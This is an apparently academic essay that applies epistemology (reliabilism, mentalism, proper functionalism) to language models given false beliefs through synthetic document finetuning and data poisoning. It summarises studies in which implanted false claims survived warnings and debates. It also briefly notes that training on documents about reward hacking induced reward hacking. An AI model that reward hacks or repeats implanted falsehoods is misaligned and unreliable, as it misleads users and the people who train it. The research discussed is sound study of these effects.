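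Responding to agreement is generally a reasonable policy, because independent witnesses who tell the same story are good evidence. But the synthetic documents all came from a single description of an imaginary world, so their agreement was worth about as much as one document. A model might be excused for not noticing this if the documents looked genuine. However, when Slocum and colleagues tested the original Llama model, it rated the documents on most topics as highly synthetic, and training on them still changed its beliefs.

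Models can weigh a source better when it is in the prompt. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions with evidence of varying quality. Both models stated more confidence when the evidence came from an authoritative source than from an anonymous post or an individual. They were less consistent in other respects. Passages that reached the right answer through guesswork or vague memory raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 67% to 85%, slightly more than good evidence did. Its stated confidence hardly changed, but two other measures of its confidence rose slightly, as if the guesswork were real support.

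These were older models, but the contrast with training is useful. A model can recognize a weak source when it reads one and still absorb the source's claims after training on the same text. This makes it doubtful that training gives a model beliefs *based on* evidence, even when the evidence was good. A historical internalist would have to explain why training on a document counts as having had evidence if the document's quality made so little difference to what the model learned.

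### Challenging the belief

A defeater can remove whatever support a belief has. Slocum and colleagues challenged their finetuned models in several ways. In one test, they began the prompt with "You were just finetuned on something false" and told the model to answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered belief in the implanted claims only slightly. In another, they gave the model a passage that assumed the false claim and asked what was wrong with the passage. The models usually failed to find the error unless the claim was among the least plausible.

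The researchers also set up four-turn debates in which Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions that followed from the claim. The finetuned models mostly kept their beliefs, and often tried to persuade their opponent by citing details from the invented story. Models that had the claim only from a prompt often abandoned it.

Sutradhar and Roger used a simpler challenge, in which a user asked the model whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed. Again, models finetuned on a particular claim maintained it more often than the model given its claims in the prompt.

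Slocum and colleagues found that trying to make Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, think for longer or more rigorously did not consistently reduce its belief in six implanted claims. They varied the number of reasoning steps from 0 to 30, asked for increasingly rigorous analysis, told the model to imagine thinking for anything from five seconds to a full working day, and forced it to use a fixed number of tokens. They stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model then started repeating itself.

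The model switched between the true and false claims while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it usually switched to the truth on egregious claims and to the falsehood on more plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training may not teach models to question their deeply held beliefs, but that future training might.

Resistance of this kind shows that a belief is stable, but not that it is justified. A defeater can remove a belief's justification even if the believer ignores it, as in Brown's example of the dogmatist. The tests also differ in how much they should have changed the models' beliefs. Longer reasoning supplies no new evidence. It can help the cake model recall the old recipes, but it can't reveal when a bridge opened. But Sonnet's contradictions were new evidence against the claims. When a model answered them by citing the invented story, it relied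 on material the debate had called into question, though it may have had no way to know this.

The warning about finetuning is different because it gives the models reason to doubt the source of the implanted claim. It was true, and the models received it just before being asked about that claim. A person given a similar warning before being asked about Indonesia and BRICS would probably become much less sure. The models adjusted only slightly, which seems too little, at least for claims that have little support apart from the finetuning.

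### Telling a model that some of its training was false

Developers could also give a model a more general warning that doesn't identify any false claim. Sam Marks, who worked on synthetic document finetuning, recommends telling models about the technique if anyone uses it outside research. Marks compares this to a college virology course in which the professor says on the first day that some of the material will be false to hinder students who might want to build a weapon. Marks thinks most people would still trust the professor about other things.

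Jan Kulveit, a critic of the technique, is less reassured. Pretraining text inevitably contains lies and propaganda, but finetuning is one of the few ways developers can give a model information it ought to be able to trust. In a passage drafted largely by AI models, Kulveit suggested that if developers admit to lying in finetuning, a model could come to distrust everything it learns. Marks asked whether this would still happen if developers said that the false virology textbooks they had inserted were the only thing they had deliberately falsified.

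The narrower warning should do less damage. Suppose a model learns that a fraction *f* of its virology beliefs are planted falsehoods but can't tell which. If it would otherwise give one of these beliefs probability *c*, it should now give it about (1 − *f*)*c*. When *f* is 1%, a belief held at 95% falls to about 94% and can easily stay justified. When *f* is one half, the same belief falls below 50%. The model's beliefs about bridges shouldn't change in either case if it has good reason to believe the developers about the limits of the deception, but Kulveit worries that it might not.

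A model may have some evidence about which of its beliefs to suspect. Slocum and colleagues found that models asked whether they held any surprising beliefs often stated the implanted claim, because the synthetic documents had presented it as surprising. A model that took a general warning seriously could start by doubting the beliefs it would report as surprising, and these would then lose more justification than its other beliefs.

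Slocum and colleagues trained one group of models on 40,000 paraphrases of a public description of synthetic document finetuning before using the technique to implant false claims. They gave another group the description in the prompt after implanting the claims. The description did not visibly reduce either group's belief in the claims. However, it covered what researchers can do to models in general, so a model could accept all of it without concluding that anyone had done this to that model.

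A warning can also be false. Suppose both bridge models read the same notice that much of their training text about bridges was forged, but the notice is true for only one of them. The models are still duplicates after reading it, so mentalism implies that they lose the same amount of justification. The model trained on genuine documents therefore becomes less justified in its true belief because it read a false notice.

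## Which process must be reliable, and in which world

Mentalists judge the two bridge models only by what is inside them, so they give both the same verdict. Process reliabilists ask how often the process that produced the answer 1931 leads to true beliefs. The answer depends on how we describe the process and in which world we measure its success.

### One answer, many processes

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It answers 990 of them from ordinary text and gets 891 (90%) right. It answers the other 10 from implanted claims, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F, and gets all 10 wrong.

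The process that produced that answer can be described in three ways, each with a different reliability. *Answering from training* was right 891 times out of 1,000, or 89.1%. *Answering from fabricated documents* was right 0 times out of 10. If 50 of the questions were about baking, including those 10, then *answering questions about baking* was right 36 times out of 50, or 72%.

Choosing among such descriptions is called the *generality problem*. Sosa (1991), in *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*, describes two ways to choose badly. A type of process may be so specific that it has only one output. If we allow such types, every true belief comes from a perfectly reliable process and is automatically justified. A type may also be too generic, like perception, which covers both a good look in daylight and a glimpse through fog.

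"Answering from fabricated documents" seems too specific a description of the process, because the word "fabricated" nearly guarantees a reliability of zero before anyone tests the model. "Answering from synthetic documents" is fairer, but its reliability depends on what people put in the documents. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a single model. If that model had learned all 40 and been asked about each once, the process would have been 50% reliable.

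A reliabilist might instead sort processes by what happens inside the believer, which is roughly how we distinguish perception from wishful thinking. On this view, the bridge models use the same process whether or not anyone forged their documents. But sorting by internal features may still separate some implanted claims from ordinary knowledge. The adversarial probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, so the model must have represented them somewhat differently. A process type defined by that difference could be very unreliable, though it would exclude the false reports of events after the cutoff, which the probe missed.

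Madison (2021) points out in *Reliabilists Should Still Fear the Demon* that reliabilists also have to decide when and where a process must be reliable. Suppose a baking craze leads people to ask about cakes so often that half of the model's next 1,000 answers draw on implanted claims. Answering from training now gives the right answer in only 450 of the 1,000 cases. It would be odd if this made the model's belief that Paris is the capital of France unjustified, since nothing in the model has changed.

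Madison argues that a track record is the wrong measure of reliability. If surgery gave someone a perfect ability to add, that ability would be reliable even if they died before using it. Guessing is unreliable even when a student guesses every answer on a quiz correctly. Reliability depends on how often a process *would* lead to true beliefs across some suitable range of circumstances, and most of the difficulty is in choosing that range.

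### What training does with errors

Reliabilists care about how a belief was formed, and a model forms most of its beliefs in training. Krestnikov's experiments are some evidence of how well training separates truth from error. The model with 86 million weights assigned 59.0% of the probability to correct solutions when the alternatives were random errors, but it did not favour correct solutions over errors that followed a consistent rule.

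An earlier version of the paper made the effect look much larger because it compared the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and spreads the other 50% evenly over ten possible errors. The correct solution is then ten times as likely as any single error, but only as likely as all the errors combined. By the earlier method, the 86-million-weight model gave the correct solution the higher probability in 87.4% of pairs. Krestnikov now counts all the possible errors together, and has withdrawn the claims that the preference for correct solutions appears in models of every size and that it grows with the complexity of the false rule.

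The correct share against consistent false rules ranged from 43.5% in the smallest of the four main models to 48.8% in the largest. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%, which is close to chance. A test on Wikipedia paragraphs had a similar result, with the models preferring the true version in 46% to 49% of pairs when the false versions swapped names consistently.

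The frequency of the errors made a large difference. When a consistent false rule accounted for 60% of the solutions, the model favored the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. (Each problem had only one false solution here, so comparing pairs is fair.) Random errors did less damage, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-weight model still gave the correct one 36.1% of the probability, well above the 20% its frequency would predict.

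A falsehood can also escape the filter without following a single simple rule. In another experiment, the wrong answer to a multiplication problem was off by one of ten amounts, depending on the last digit of a number in the problem. Models with up to about 3 billion weights could learn this pattern, and when they did, the correct answer's share fell well below 50%. When the pattern depended on two or three digits, it was harder to learn, and the share was just below 50%.

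This doesn't show that the models came to prefer the falsehood. In the 474-million-weight model, the correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability when Krestnikov compared it only with the wrong answer that fitted the pattern. The models may simply have been less sure of the correct answer. The false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication is an unexplained exception. Against that rule, the correct answer's share was above chance at every size, and it was higher in the two smallest models (about 63%) than in the two larger ones.

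All of these models are small by current standards, and most of the evidence comes from machine-written mathematics problems. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. But suppose larger models behave similarly, and imagine two archives, each with 1,000 documents about the opening of a bridge. In both archives, 400 documents give the right year. In the first, the other 600 contain scattered mistakes, with no wrong year appearing more than a few times. In the second, the other 600 all give the same forged year. A model would probably learn the right year from the first archive and the forged year from the second.

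Both archives are mostly false, and the training is the same. So we can't say how reliable training is without saying what kind of text it will be used on, including how the errors in that text are distributed.

Training, like perception, has to be reliable outright. It isn't enough that training mostly turns true text into true beliefs, because Goldman's notion of conditional reliability applies only to processes that start from beliefs, and a document in a training corpus isn't one of the model's beliefs.

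### The corpus as an environment

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman's original theory required a process to be reliable in the kind of environment where the belief was formed. In one sense, a model shares our environment. Most published text in it is presumably accurate on most subjects, so learning from text is reliable in this environment, and even a model trained on forgeries could have justified beliefs.

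In another sense, the model's environment is its corpus, since it has never encountered anything else. If the corpus is false about a subject, learning from text is unreliable there, so the model's beliefs about that subject are unjustified. This second reading is closer to how we think about Vicki. We judge her perception by what the supercomputer feeds her, even if other people in her world see perfectly well.

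In Goldman's theory, a belief is also unjustified if the believer could also have used another reliable process and would not have held the belief after doing so. The cake model might fail this condition, since it could have used the old recipes. But in the example where it mentioned 350°F, its final answer was still 450°F, so recalling the recipes was apparently not enough to change the answer.

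Many reliabilists want Vicki's beliefs to be justified. They have mostly kept a broad description of the process and changed the world in which they measure its reliability. They were writing about people, and this section extends their views to a model trained on a consistent false corpus. Unless stated otherwise, the process is learning from text.

### Normal worlds

In 1986 Goldman proposed that the process behind a justified belief must be reliable in *normal worlds*, meaning worlds where our general beliefs about the actual world are true. We believe perception is a good guide to our surroundings, so perception is reliable in every normal world. Vicki's beliefs can therefore be justified even though her world isn't normal.

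We presumably also believe that when many serious documents agree, they are usually right. If so, learning from such documents is reliable in normal worlds, and a model trained on a false corpus can have justified beliefs. The two bridge models would be equally justified, as Cohen's argument requires. The cake model is harder to assess because many of us now believe that researchers train models on invented documents. If that counts as one of our general beliefs, normal worlds contain invented documents too.

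Goldman abandoned the theory two years later, and one reason he gave was that it was unclear which beliefs count. Graham lists several others: it isn't clear who "we" are, or whether the answer changes over time, and very different worlds might all fit our general beliefs. John Pollock and Joseph Cruz objected that the beliefs themselves might be unjustified, in which case a society that believed in witchcraft would have normal worlds with witches in them. Defining "we" is especially awkward with models, because if a model trained on a false corpus is one of us, its false beliefs help determine which worlds are normal.

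The theory also has a counterexample, which Goldman credited to Cohen. In a possible world with clairvoyance waves, people use them to detect their surroundings as accurately as we do with light and sound. Their clairvoyant beliefs seem justified, but clairvoyance is not reliable in worlds that fit *our* general beliefs. Similarly, if horoscopes gave accurate forecasts in another world, a model trained on them there would form many true beliefs about the future, but none of them would be justified by our standards of normality.

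### Apt and adroit belief

Sosa allows the verdict to vary with the environment we have in mind. In the 1991 paper, an intellectual virtue is a disposition to be right about a certain field of questions, in certain conditions and in a certain environment. Human sight, for example, might be a disposition to be right about the shapes and colours of objects, in good light and at arm's length, on the surface of the Earth. The victim's way of forming beliefs from experience is a virtue relative to our environment, and her beliefs are justified relative to our environment but not relative to the demon's.

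This applies quite well to language models. The field could be the opening dates of bridges, the conditions could be that many training documents agree on a date, and the environment could be ordinary published text. Learning the date from the documents is a virtue relative to that environment, even in a model that happened to receive forgeries, but not relative to the forged corpus.

Sosa thinks some victims are internally worse off than we are. Suppose demons choose someone's beliefs by throwing dice, and the beliefs happen to match a normal person's. Something is wrong with this victim, because the beliefs have no connection to experience. A trained model avoids this defect because its beliefs depend on its training text. But Sosa also requires that a believer not be grossly worse at finding the truth than others in its group, and the default group is humanity. Slocum and colleagues' model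 learned false claims from documents that it could recognize as synthetic. It may do badly compared with careful human readers, though not necessarily compared with other models.

Graham describes two sorts of justification that Sosa later distinguished. A belief is *apt-justified* if it comes from a virtue that is reliable in the believer's own world, and *adroit-justified* if that virtue is reliable in the actual world. Vicki's beliefs are adroit-justified but not apt-justified.

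This version is less useful for models. A model exists in the same world as we do, so its beliefs have both sorts of justification or neither. Sosa's earlier talk of environments works better because a corpus can be an environment without being a whole world.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Goldman doubted ordinary people judge beliefs by two such standards. Graham objects that two standards are not enough. Suppose someone puts one of the clairvoyant aliens in a vat and deceives it. Clairvoyance isn't reliable in the vat or in our world, so the alien's beliefs are neither apt-justified nor adroit-justified. Yet they seem just as justified as Vicki's.

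### "Actually" reliable

In 2002 Comesaña proposed *indexical reliabilism*, with which he tried to get two verdicts on Vicki, the demon's victim, from a single notion of justification. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is *actually* reliable. The word "actually" works somewhat like "here", which can refer to different places without having several meanings. Comesaña calls a belief *horizontally* justified if the process is reliable in our world, and *diagonally* justified if it is reliable in the believer's world. Vicki's beliefs are justified horizontally but not diagonally.

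These terms come from Robert Stalnaker's work on language. The meaning of the sentence "Vicki's beliefs come from an actually reliable process" depends on the world where someone says it. We can then ask in which worlds that meaning is true.

| | True in our world? | True in Vicki's world? |
|---|---|---|
| What it means when said in our world | Yes | Yes |
| What it means when said in Vicki's world | No | No |

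The horizontal reading is the top row, and the diagonal reading runs from the top left to the bottom right. Ball and Blome-Tillmann, in *Indexical Reliabilism and the New Evil Demon*, point out that both readings include the top left cell, which is the only one that matters when people in our world ask whether the sentence is true. Comesaña needs one reading to be true and the other false, but both have the same truth value in that cell.

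Comesaña could say instead that "actually" has two uses. In "If the bridge had opened later, it would be newer than it actually is", the word refers to our world. In "If the bridge had opened later, people would actually have used it", it refers to the imagined one. Ball and Blome-Tillmann accept that this produces the two readings, but it makes the word ambiguous, so the theory loses its advantage over Sosa's. *A Challenge for Indexical Reliabilism* likewise concludes that the theory is untenable until someone explains how "actually reliable" works without introducing two concepts of justification.

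Ball and Blome-Tillmann give another example that is especially relevant to models. In *The Matrix*, Neo escapes from his vat. Looking back, he may think that his old beliefs were as justified as his new ones. But he can't explain this by saying that his senses were reliable in one world and unreliable in another, because he has been in the same world all along.

Developers who assess a model are in Mr Anderson's position, because they share a world with it. If learning from text is reliable in that world, the model's beliefs are justified on both readings. Comesaña could require that the process be actually reliable *here and now*. Developers surrounded by accurate text could then truthfully call the model's beliefs justified. But the same claim would be false if the model made it and "here" meant its corpus.

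The same problem arises for Vicki even without the added words. Faria (2017), in *Dois exorcismos para afastar o novo génio maligno*, discusses Graham's objection that Vicki's beliefs are horizontally justified when we describe them but not when she does. Faria finds this conclusion bizarre. Ball and Blome-Tillmann add that if a belief is justified in one sense and unjustified in another, we still don't know whether the believer ought to hold it.

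### Home worlds

Brad Majors and Sarah Sawyer proposed in 2005 that a process must be reliable in the believer's *home world*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this world as the set of environments that determine what the believer's thoughts are about. The proposal depends on content externalism. If your thoughts are about trees because you have lived among trees, your perception has to be reliable in places like the ones where you lived, no matter where you are now.

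A model's home world is presumably ours if its words get their reference from the people who wrote its text, or from the people whose words a forger borrowed. Learning from text is reliable here, so the model's beliefs can be justified even if it has never read an accurate sentence about bridges.

Tyler Burge's related view, which Graham discusses, suggests the opposite. Burge measures the reliability of perception in *normal circumstances*, the ones that explain how perceptual states came to represent what they do through repeated causal contact with those things. For a model, the nearest equivalent is the circumstances of its training. There would then be no better circumstances in which to assess a model trained from scratch on false text, and its beliefs on the subject would be unjustified. The cake model's beliefs would have a better claim to justification because its pretraining text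 was mostly ordinary.

The view has an odd consequence for the woman whose deception begins after thirty normal years. Her new beliefs remain justified because her perception is reliable in her home world. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, she would be correct in thinking that her new beliefs are justified but mistaken if she inferred that they come from reliable processes. The view may also be too strict about people who have never left their home world. If philosophers discovered that nothing is really coloured, the view would imply that everyone's colour beliefs had been unjustified all along.

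Graham asks more generally why reliability in one place should help a belief formed in another. Graham's Scottish banknotes would buy coffee in Glasgow, but that doesn't help him buy any in New Jersey. This is a problem for normal worlds and adroit justification too. If the forged bridge model's method works well on honest text, that so far shows only that its belief *would* have been justified if the text had been honest. Graham's own solution appeals to proper function.

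### Reliability that never shows

Baysan (2017), in *A New Response to the New Evil Demon Problem*, thinks reliabilists never needed to change their theory. A process is reliable if it is disposed to produce true beliefs, and things can have dispositions they never display. Suppose a sorcerer guards a fragile vase and casts a protective spell whenever someone hits it. The vase never breaks, but it is still fragile. In the same way, Vicki's perception could be reliable even though the supercomputer prevents it from ever producing a true belief.

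If Baysan is right, Graham's banknotes are no longer a good comparison, because Vicki's perception is reliable where she is. A model trained on a false corpus could also have justified beliefs, since the same training would have given it true beliefs if the text had been accurate. With a model, we can check this by running the same algorithm on accurate text.

But whether the cake model still has the disposition depends on which process we mean. The sorcerer and the supercomputer leave the vase and Vicki's perception as they were, but finetuning changed the cake model's weights and then stopped, so nothing is now preventing the model from answering 350°F. If the process is answering from its present weights, finetuning was more like replacing the glass vase with a steel one. If the process is learning from text, the disposition is still there, because further training on accurate recipes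 would presumably bring 350°F back.

Madison replies that reliability, unlike fragility, depends on surroundings. A vase is fragile because of what it is made of, so an exact copy would be equally fragile anywhere. But two thinkers who are exact duplicates can form beliefs by the same process, and it can be reliable in one's surroundings and unreliable in the other's. Baysan says that a reliable process mostly produces true beliefs "in the right circumstances". But someone has to specify those circumstances, and presumably they include no demon. Madison concludes that Baysan has also chosen a special set of worlds, without admitting it.

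Language models make this reply more pressing. A model that believes whatever most of its training text agrees on would learn truths from mostly true text and falsehoods from mostly false text. If we count only mostly true text as the right circumstances, we credit the model with the text's accuracy. In Krestnikov's experiments, training did favour the truth a little, but mainly when the errors were scattered.

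Madison also imagines a demon that exists in every world where its victims do and can't fail to deceive them. The victims' perception then doesn't work in any possible circumstances, so it isn't even disposed to produce true beliefs, but they seem no less justified. Baysan could deny that such a demon is possible.

Madison's last objection is about the value of justification. We can see why anyone would want justified beliefs if they are likely to be true, but Baysan allows that all of a believer's justified beliefs can be false, which makes it harder to see what is good about them. The other repairs face the same objection, because they are all meant to allow a victim who is justified and nearly always wrong.

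### How the verdicts compare

The verdicts in the table assume that the process is learning from text in general. If we describe it more narrowly, as learning from *fabricated* text, it is unreliable in all of these worlds, and every verdict becomes "unjustified". The choice of world can therefore make a deceived model's beliefs justified only if we describe the process broadly.

| View | Where the process must be reliable | Verdict on a model trained on a false corpus | What could reverse the verdict |
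|---|---|---|---|
| Original reliabilism | The kind of environment where the belief was formed | Unjustified, if that environment is the corpus | Counting our whole world as the environment |
| Normal worlds | Worlds that fit our general beliefs | Justified | Including synthetic documents among the things we generally believe in |
| Virtue relative to an environment | Whichever environment we have in mind | Justified relative to ordinary text, unjustified relative to the corpus | Comparing the model with careful human readers |
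| Apt justification | The believer's own world | Justified, because that world is ours | Treating the corpus as a world of its own |
| Adroit justification | Our actual world | Justified | Discovering that most text in our world is false |
| Indexical reliabilism | The world that "actually" refers to | Justified on both readings | Adding "here and now", if "here" means the corpus |
| Home worlds | The environments that give the model's words their content | Justified, if those are the environments of human writers | Treating the corpus as the model's home |
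| Reliability as a disposition | The right circumstances | Justified, if those include accurate text | Taking the process to be answering from the present weights |

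## Whether it matters why the text was false

Process reliabilists don't usually ask why somebody wrote a falsehood. Yet it seems worse for a developer to lie to a model than for the model to learn someone's honest mistake. This may only be a judgment about the developer, but some theories of justification imply that the difference also affects whether the model's beliefs are justified.

### Three sources of the same wrong date

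The documents that wrongly gave 1931 as the bridge's opening date could have had different origins. A developer might have fabricated them to see what the model would learn. An outsider might have planted them on websites that the developer was likely to collect. Or a newspaper might have printed the wrong year and later writers might have copied it in good faith. If the text and the rest of training are the same, all three histories produce the same weights.

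Mentalism and historical internalism therefore treat the three models alike, as they did the original pair. So does process reliabilism, unless we describe the process by its source, for example as learning from *planted* text.

Synthetic document finetuning is a documented case of fabrication by the model's trainer. The nearest evidence on poisoning by an outsider comes from simulations. Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. *Layer of Truth* concerns continual pretraining, in which developers keep training a model on new text to update it. The researchers generated plausible false alternatives to well-established facts, in styles ranging from social media posts to academic writing, and mixed them with accurate text. Very little exposure was enough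 to reverse a model's belief. In both studies the researchers supplied the falsehoods and trained the models themselves, so strictly speaking these were fabrications by the trainer that imitated an attack.

Some false text is the result of honest error. A model trained only on books printed before 1850 would learn from many of them to attribute cholera to bad air. The books' authors weren't lying, and some had noticed that the disease was common in places that smelled bad.

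### Faculties that work as they should

*Proper functionalism* is the theory most likely to separate these cases. It holds that a belief has the right standing only if the faculties that produced it are working as they are supposed to. Alvin Plantinga developed it as a theory of *warrant*, his name for whatever distinguishes knowledge from merely true belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* retells one of his examples. An ageing forest ranger has wind chimes hanging from a bough. Without realizing it, he has become too deaf to hear them, and he sometimes hallucinates their sound. One day he hallucinates it and concludes that the wind is blowing, which happens to be true. Everything seems fine to him, but he doesn't know that the wind is blowing. Plantinga's explanation is that the ranger's hearing has malfunctioned.

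On a first approximation, Plantinga says that a belief is warranted if it meets four conditions:

1. The faculties that produced it are functioning properly.
2. Those faculties are aimed at producing true beliefs.
3. Their design is a good one, so beliefs that they produce in the environment they are meant for are very likely to be true.
4. The believer is in an environment of that kind.

"Design" here need not imply a designer. A doctor can say that a heart is beating as it should without having a view about who made it. Plantinga explains design in terms of God, while Ruth Millikan and Graham explain it in terms of evolution.

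Bergmann's theory of justification keeps the first three conditions, drops the fourth, and adds that the believer must not take the belief to be defeated. Vicki's beliefs can meet these conditions even though she is not in the environment her perception was designed for, because her perception is working properly, its design is aimed at truth, and the design would succeed in that environment.

Models have designers, who can tell us what they intended. If a developer wants a model to learn truths, and not only to predict text, poisoned documents and honest mistakes both put the model in Vicki's position, because its learning works as intended but the text is false. On Bergmann's theory, the belief that the bridge opened in 1931 can be justified in both cases.

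Graham's version could give a different result, because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. On Graham's account, an effect of a thing is one of its functions if the thing exists partly because earlier things of its kind, or earlier stages of the same thing, had that effect. Hearts exist because past hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is their function. Hearts also make a noise, but that isn't a function because it doesn't explain why there are hearts. Trial-and-error learning can create functions in the same way as evolution, since it keeps what has worked.

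Training a model resembles trial-and-error learning, in that adjustments to the weights survive because they improve the model's predictions. This suggests that what survives has the function of predicting text. It would also have the function of producing true beliefs if being right helped explain the successful predictions, as it presumably does when most of the corpus is accurate. But if someone trained a model from scratch on only falsehoods, being right would never have helped. Graham's theory would then seem to give the model's beliefs no justification, whether the falsehoods came from a liar or from honest authors.

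Proper functionalists have to decide where a model's functions come from. A model trained entirely on honest mistakes may have justified beliefs if its functions come from the developer's intentions, but not if they come from what succeeded in training. The two answers are closer for a model trained on a mostly accurate corpus with a few thousand false documents about a bridge, because true beliefs could often help that model succeed in training.

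### When the designer is the deceiver

In the usual story, the demon deceives Vicki but didn't design her perception. With synthetic documents, one organization can both design a model and deceive it. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) describes how researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained several of the company's models on fabricated documents.

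In a review of Bergmann's *Justification Without Awareness*, Fumerton points out that Bergmann's theory has this implication for beliefs about our surroundings: if an evil demon had designed us to form false ones in response to our experiences, they would be unjustified, even if our experiences were just as they are now. Fumerton expects many internalists to find this as hard to accept as what reliabilists say about Vicki.

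Whether a proper functionalist would count the cake model's belief as justified depends on which design we consider. We could consider only the finetuning, which was meant to make the model believe something false. The way proper functionalists treat people gives this approach some support. Our minds may be aimed at truth in general but have parts with other purposes. If a woman sees what she hopes to see because part of her design promotes comfort, a proper functionalist can say that her belief is unjustified, however good the rest of her design is. By the same reasoning, the cake model's belief in 450°F is unjustified because the step that produced it wasn't aimed at truth.

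Alternatively, we can look at the whole training process and treat the documents as part of the model's surroundings. A manufacturer who builds an accurate thermometer and then holds a match under it hasn't changed what the thermometer is for. The thermometer still works properly, but its surroundings make the reading misleading. If training is designed to learn truths from text, then false text misleads the model in the same way, even when the designer supplies it.

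Finetuning changes the model's weights, but that alone doesn't make it a redesign, like painting new numbers on the thermometer. Training on true documents changes the weights too, and if every change counted as a redesign, we could never say that a model had simply learned something. Synthetic document finetuning trains the model on text in the ordinary way, so it is more plausibly an input than a direct edit to the weights is. Graham has a related restriction for people: a device grafted onto your brain can't justify your beliefs, even if it is accurate, unless you acquired it in a way that gives it a function *for you*. A direct edit looks more like this kind of graft than finetuning does.

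Still, Slocum and colleagues chose the number and content of the documents to make the false claim take hold, and nobody would teach a student that way if they wanted the student to learn the truth. The thermometer comparison is much fairer to a developer who adds a few false documents to an otherwise ordinary corpus than to one who keeps producing them until the model gives the desired answer.

It also matters who the designer is. Meta made Llama, the model that Slocum and colleagues used for most of their experiments, so the deceivers were outsiders. If justification depended on whether the same organization had designed and deceived the model, Meta could make the cake belief unjustified by running the same finetuning itself, which is hard to believe. A proper functionalist would do better to ask what each step was for, whoever carried it out. But then poisoning becomes harder to classify,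 because the poisoner's documents are meant to deceive while the developer's training on them is meant to inform. The developer's purpose seems more relevant, since the developer ran the training.

If we judge the step by its purpose, the bridge model whose developer fabricated the documents is unjustified in believing 1931, while the other two can be justified, although all three have the same weights. This fits Bergmann's concession that only some of our deceived duplicates are justified. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Todd Long objects that it is counterintuitive to call a demon victim's beliefs unjustified just because the victim forms them in ways that go against the victim's own design.

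Bergmann's reply draws on his treatment of *Swampman*, a perfect duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has no designer and no evolutionary history, yet his beliefs may seem fine. Bergmann argues that they seem fine only so far as we think of them as fitting responses to his experiences, and that we think of them this way only so far as we imagine his mind working properly. Similarly, someone who feels that all three bridge models are equally justified might be imagining that all three are working properly. But that is also a reason to favour the view based on the whole training process, because on that view all three are working properly.

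The theory also has a problem with well-intentioned design. Chris Tucker imagines a person whose design leads him to believe Gödel's incompleteness theorem solely because he believes that his students hate a certain beer. The theorem is a necessary truth, so this way of believing it can never produce a false belief, and the design could be aimed at truth. But the students' hatred of a beer is no reason to believe a theorem. Now suppose that a developer edits a model's weights so that it gives the correct date for the bridge, 1934, but gives it nothing that supports this date. The edit was aimed at truth and it works. If the edit counts as part of the model's design, Bergmann's conditions seem to be met, but the model has no more reason to answer 1934 than it would have had to answer 1931 after a malicious edit. A proper functionalist could accept that the answer is justified, since Bergmann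 thinks that which experiences support which beliefs already depends on a creature's design. Otherwise, support seems to matter more than the developer's motives.

### People who learned from bad sources

In some human cases, a belief's origin does seem to affect how justified it is. Audi's brainwashed believer is as blameless as Vicki but seems less justified, and the obvious difference between them is how they came to hold their beliefs.

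An internalist can reply that whether a brainwashed person's belief is justified depends on what the brainwashing produced. If it produced only a conviction, the believer lacks the kind of experiences that support Vicki's beliefs, so the belief is unsupported. If it also produced vivid memories of good reasons, the believer is more like Hilary, the brain in a vat whose induced memory of eating oatmeal can justify his belief about breakfast. The brainwasher's motive makes no difference, because someone who brainwashed people into believing only truths, without giving them any reasons, would also leave their beliefs unsupported.

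Goldman's 1988 paper on strong and weak justification describes a case with no deceiver. A member of a scientifically backward culture predicts the outcome of a battle by consulting the zodiac, a method his culture approves. Nobody there has thought of statistics or experiments. To Goldman, the belief seems unjustified because the method is bad, but it is hard to fault the man for using the only methods he has. If the belief is unjustified, then doing as well as one can with what one has been taught isn't enough for justification.

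Mentalists can accept that. Their view implies that the man's mental duplicate in a world where the stars really did foretell battles would be no better justified, but it leaves open how well justified either man is. They could say that the position of the stars is not evidence about battles, whatever anyone has told him, or that the agreement of everyone he trusts is evidence and makes his belief reasonable. The second answer seems more natural for the model trained on old medical books, which would have learned from thousands of doctors, some of whom reported what they had seen.

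Srinivasan (2020), in *Radical Externalism*, presents cases in which the falsehoods serve a purpose. In one, Radha lives in rural India with a husband who beats her, and she believes she deserves it. Her parents, elders and friends agree, no one she knows has ever said otherwise, and she comes to the same conclusion when she thinks it over carefully. Srinivasan judges that her belief is excused but unjustified, because a patriarchal illusion has cut her off from the truth. Yet Radha seems to be in the same position as a brain in a vat, since both believe what their evidence suggests and do as well as anyone could in their place. Internalists who say the brain is justified therefore need to explain why Radha isn't, or accept that she is.

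Srinivasan suggests that our reactions differ because Radha's case involves *bad ideology*, in which widespread false beliefs and a system of oppression sustain each other. For contrast, Srinivasan imagines a version of Radha whose friends, instincts and careful reflection all lead her to believe, falsely, that she deserves the last slice of cake. Internalists will probably be much more willing to call that belief justified.

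Srinivasan intends this only as an explanation of our intuitions, and denies that justification itself depends on whether bad ideology is present. Her explanation therefore doesn't support the idea that it matters why the text was false. On an externalist theory, justification depends on whether the believer has a suitable connection to the truth, and someone can lose that connection through propaganda or through an innocent mistake. If the externalist verdict is correct, the purpose of the falsehood makes that easier to see, but it isn't what makes the verdict correct.

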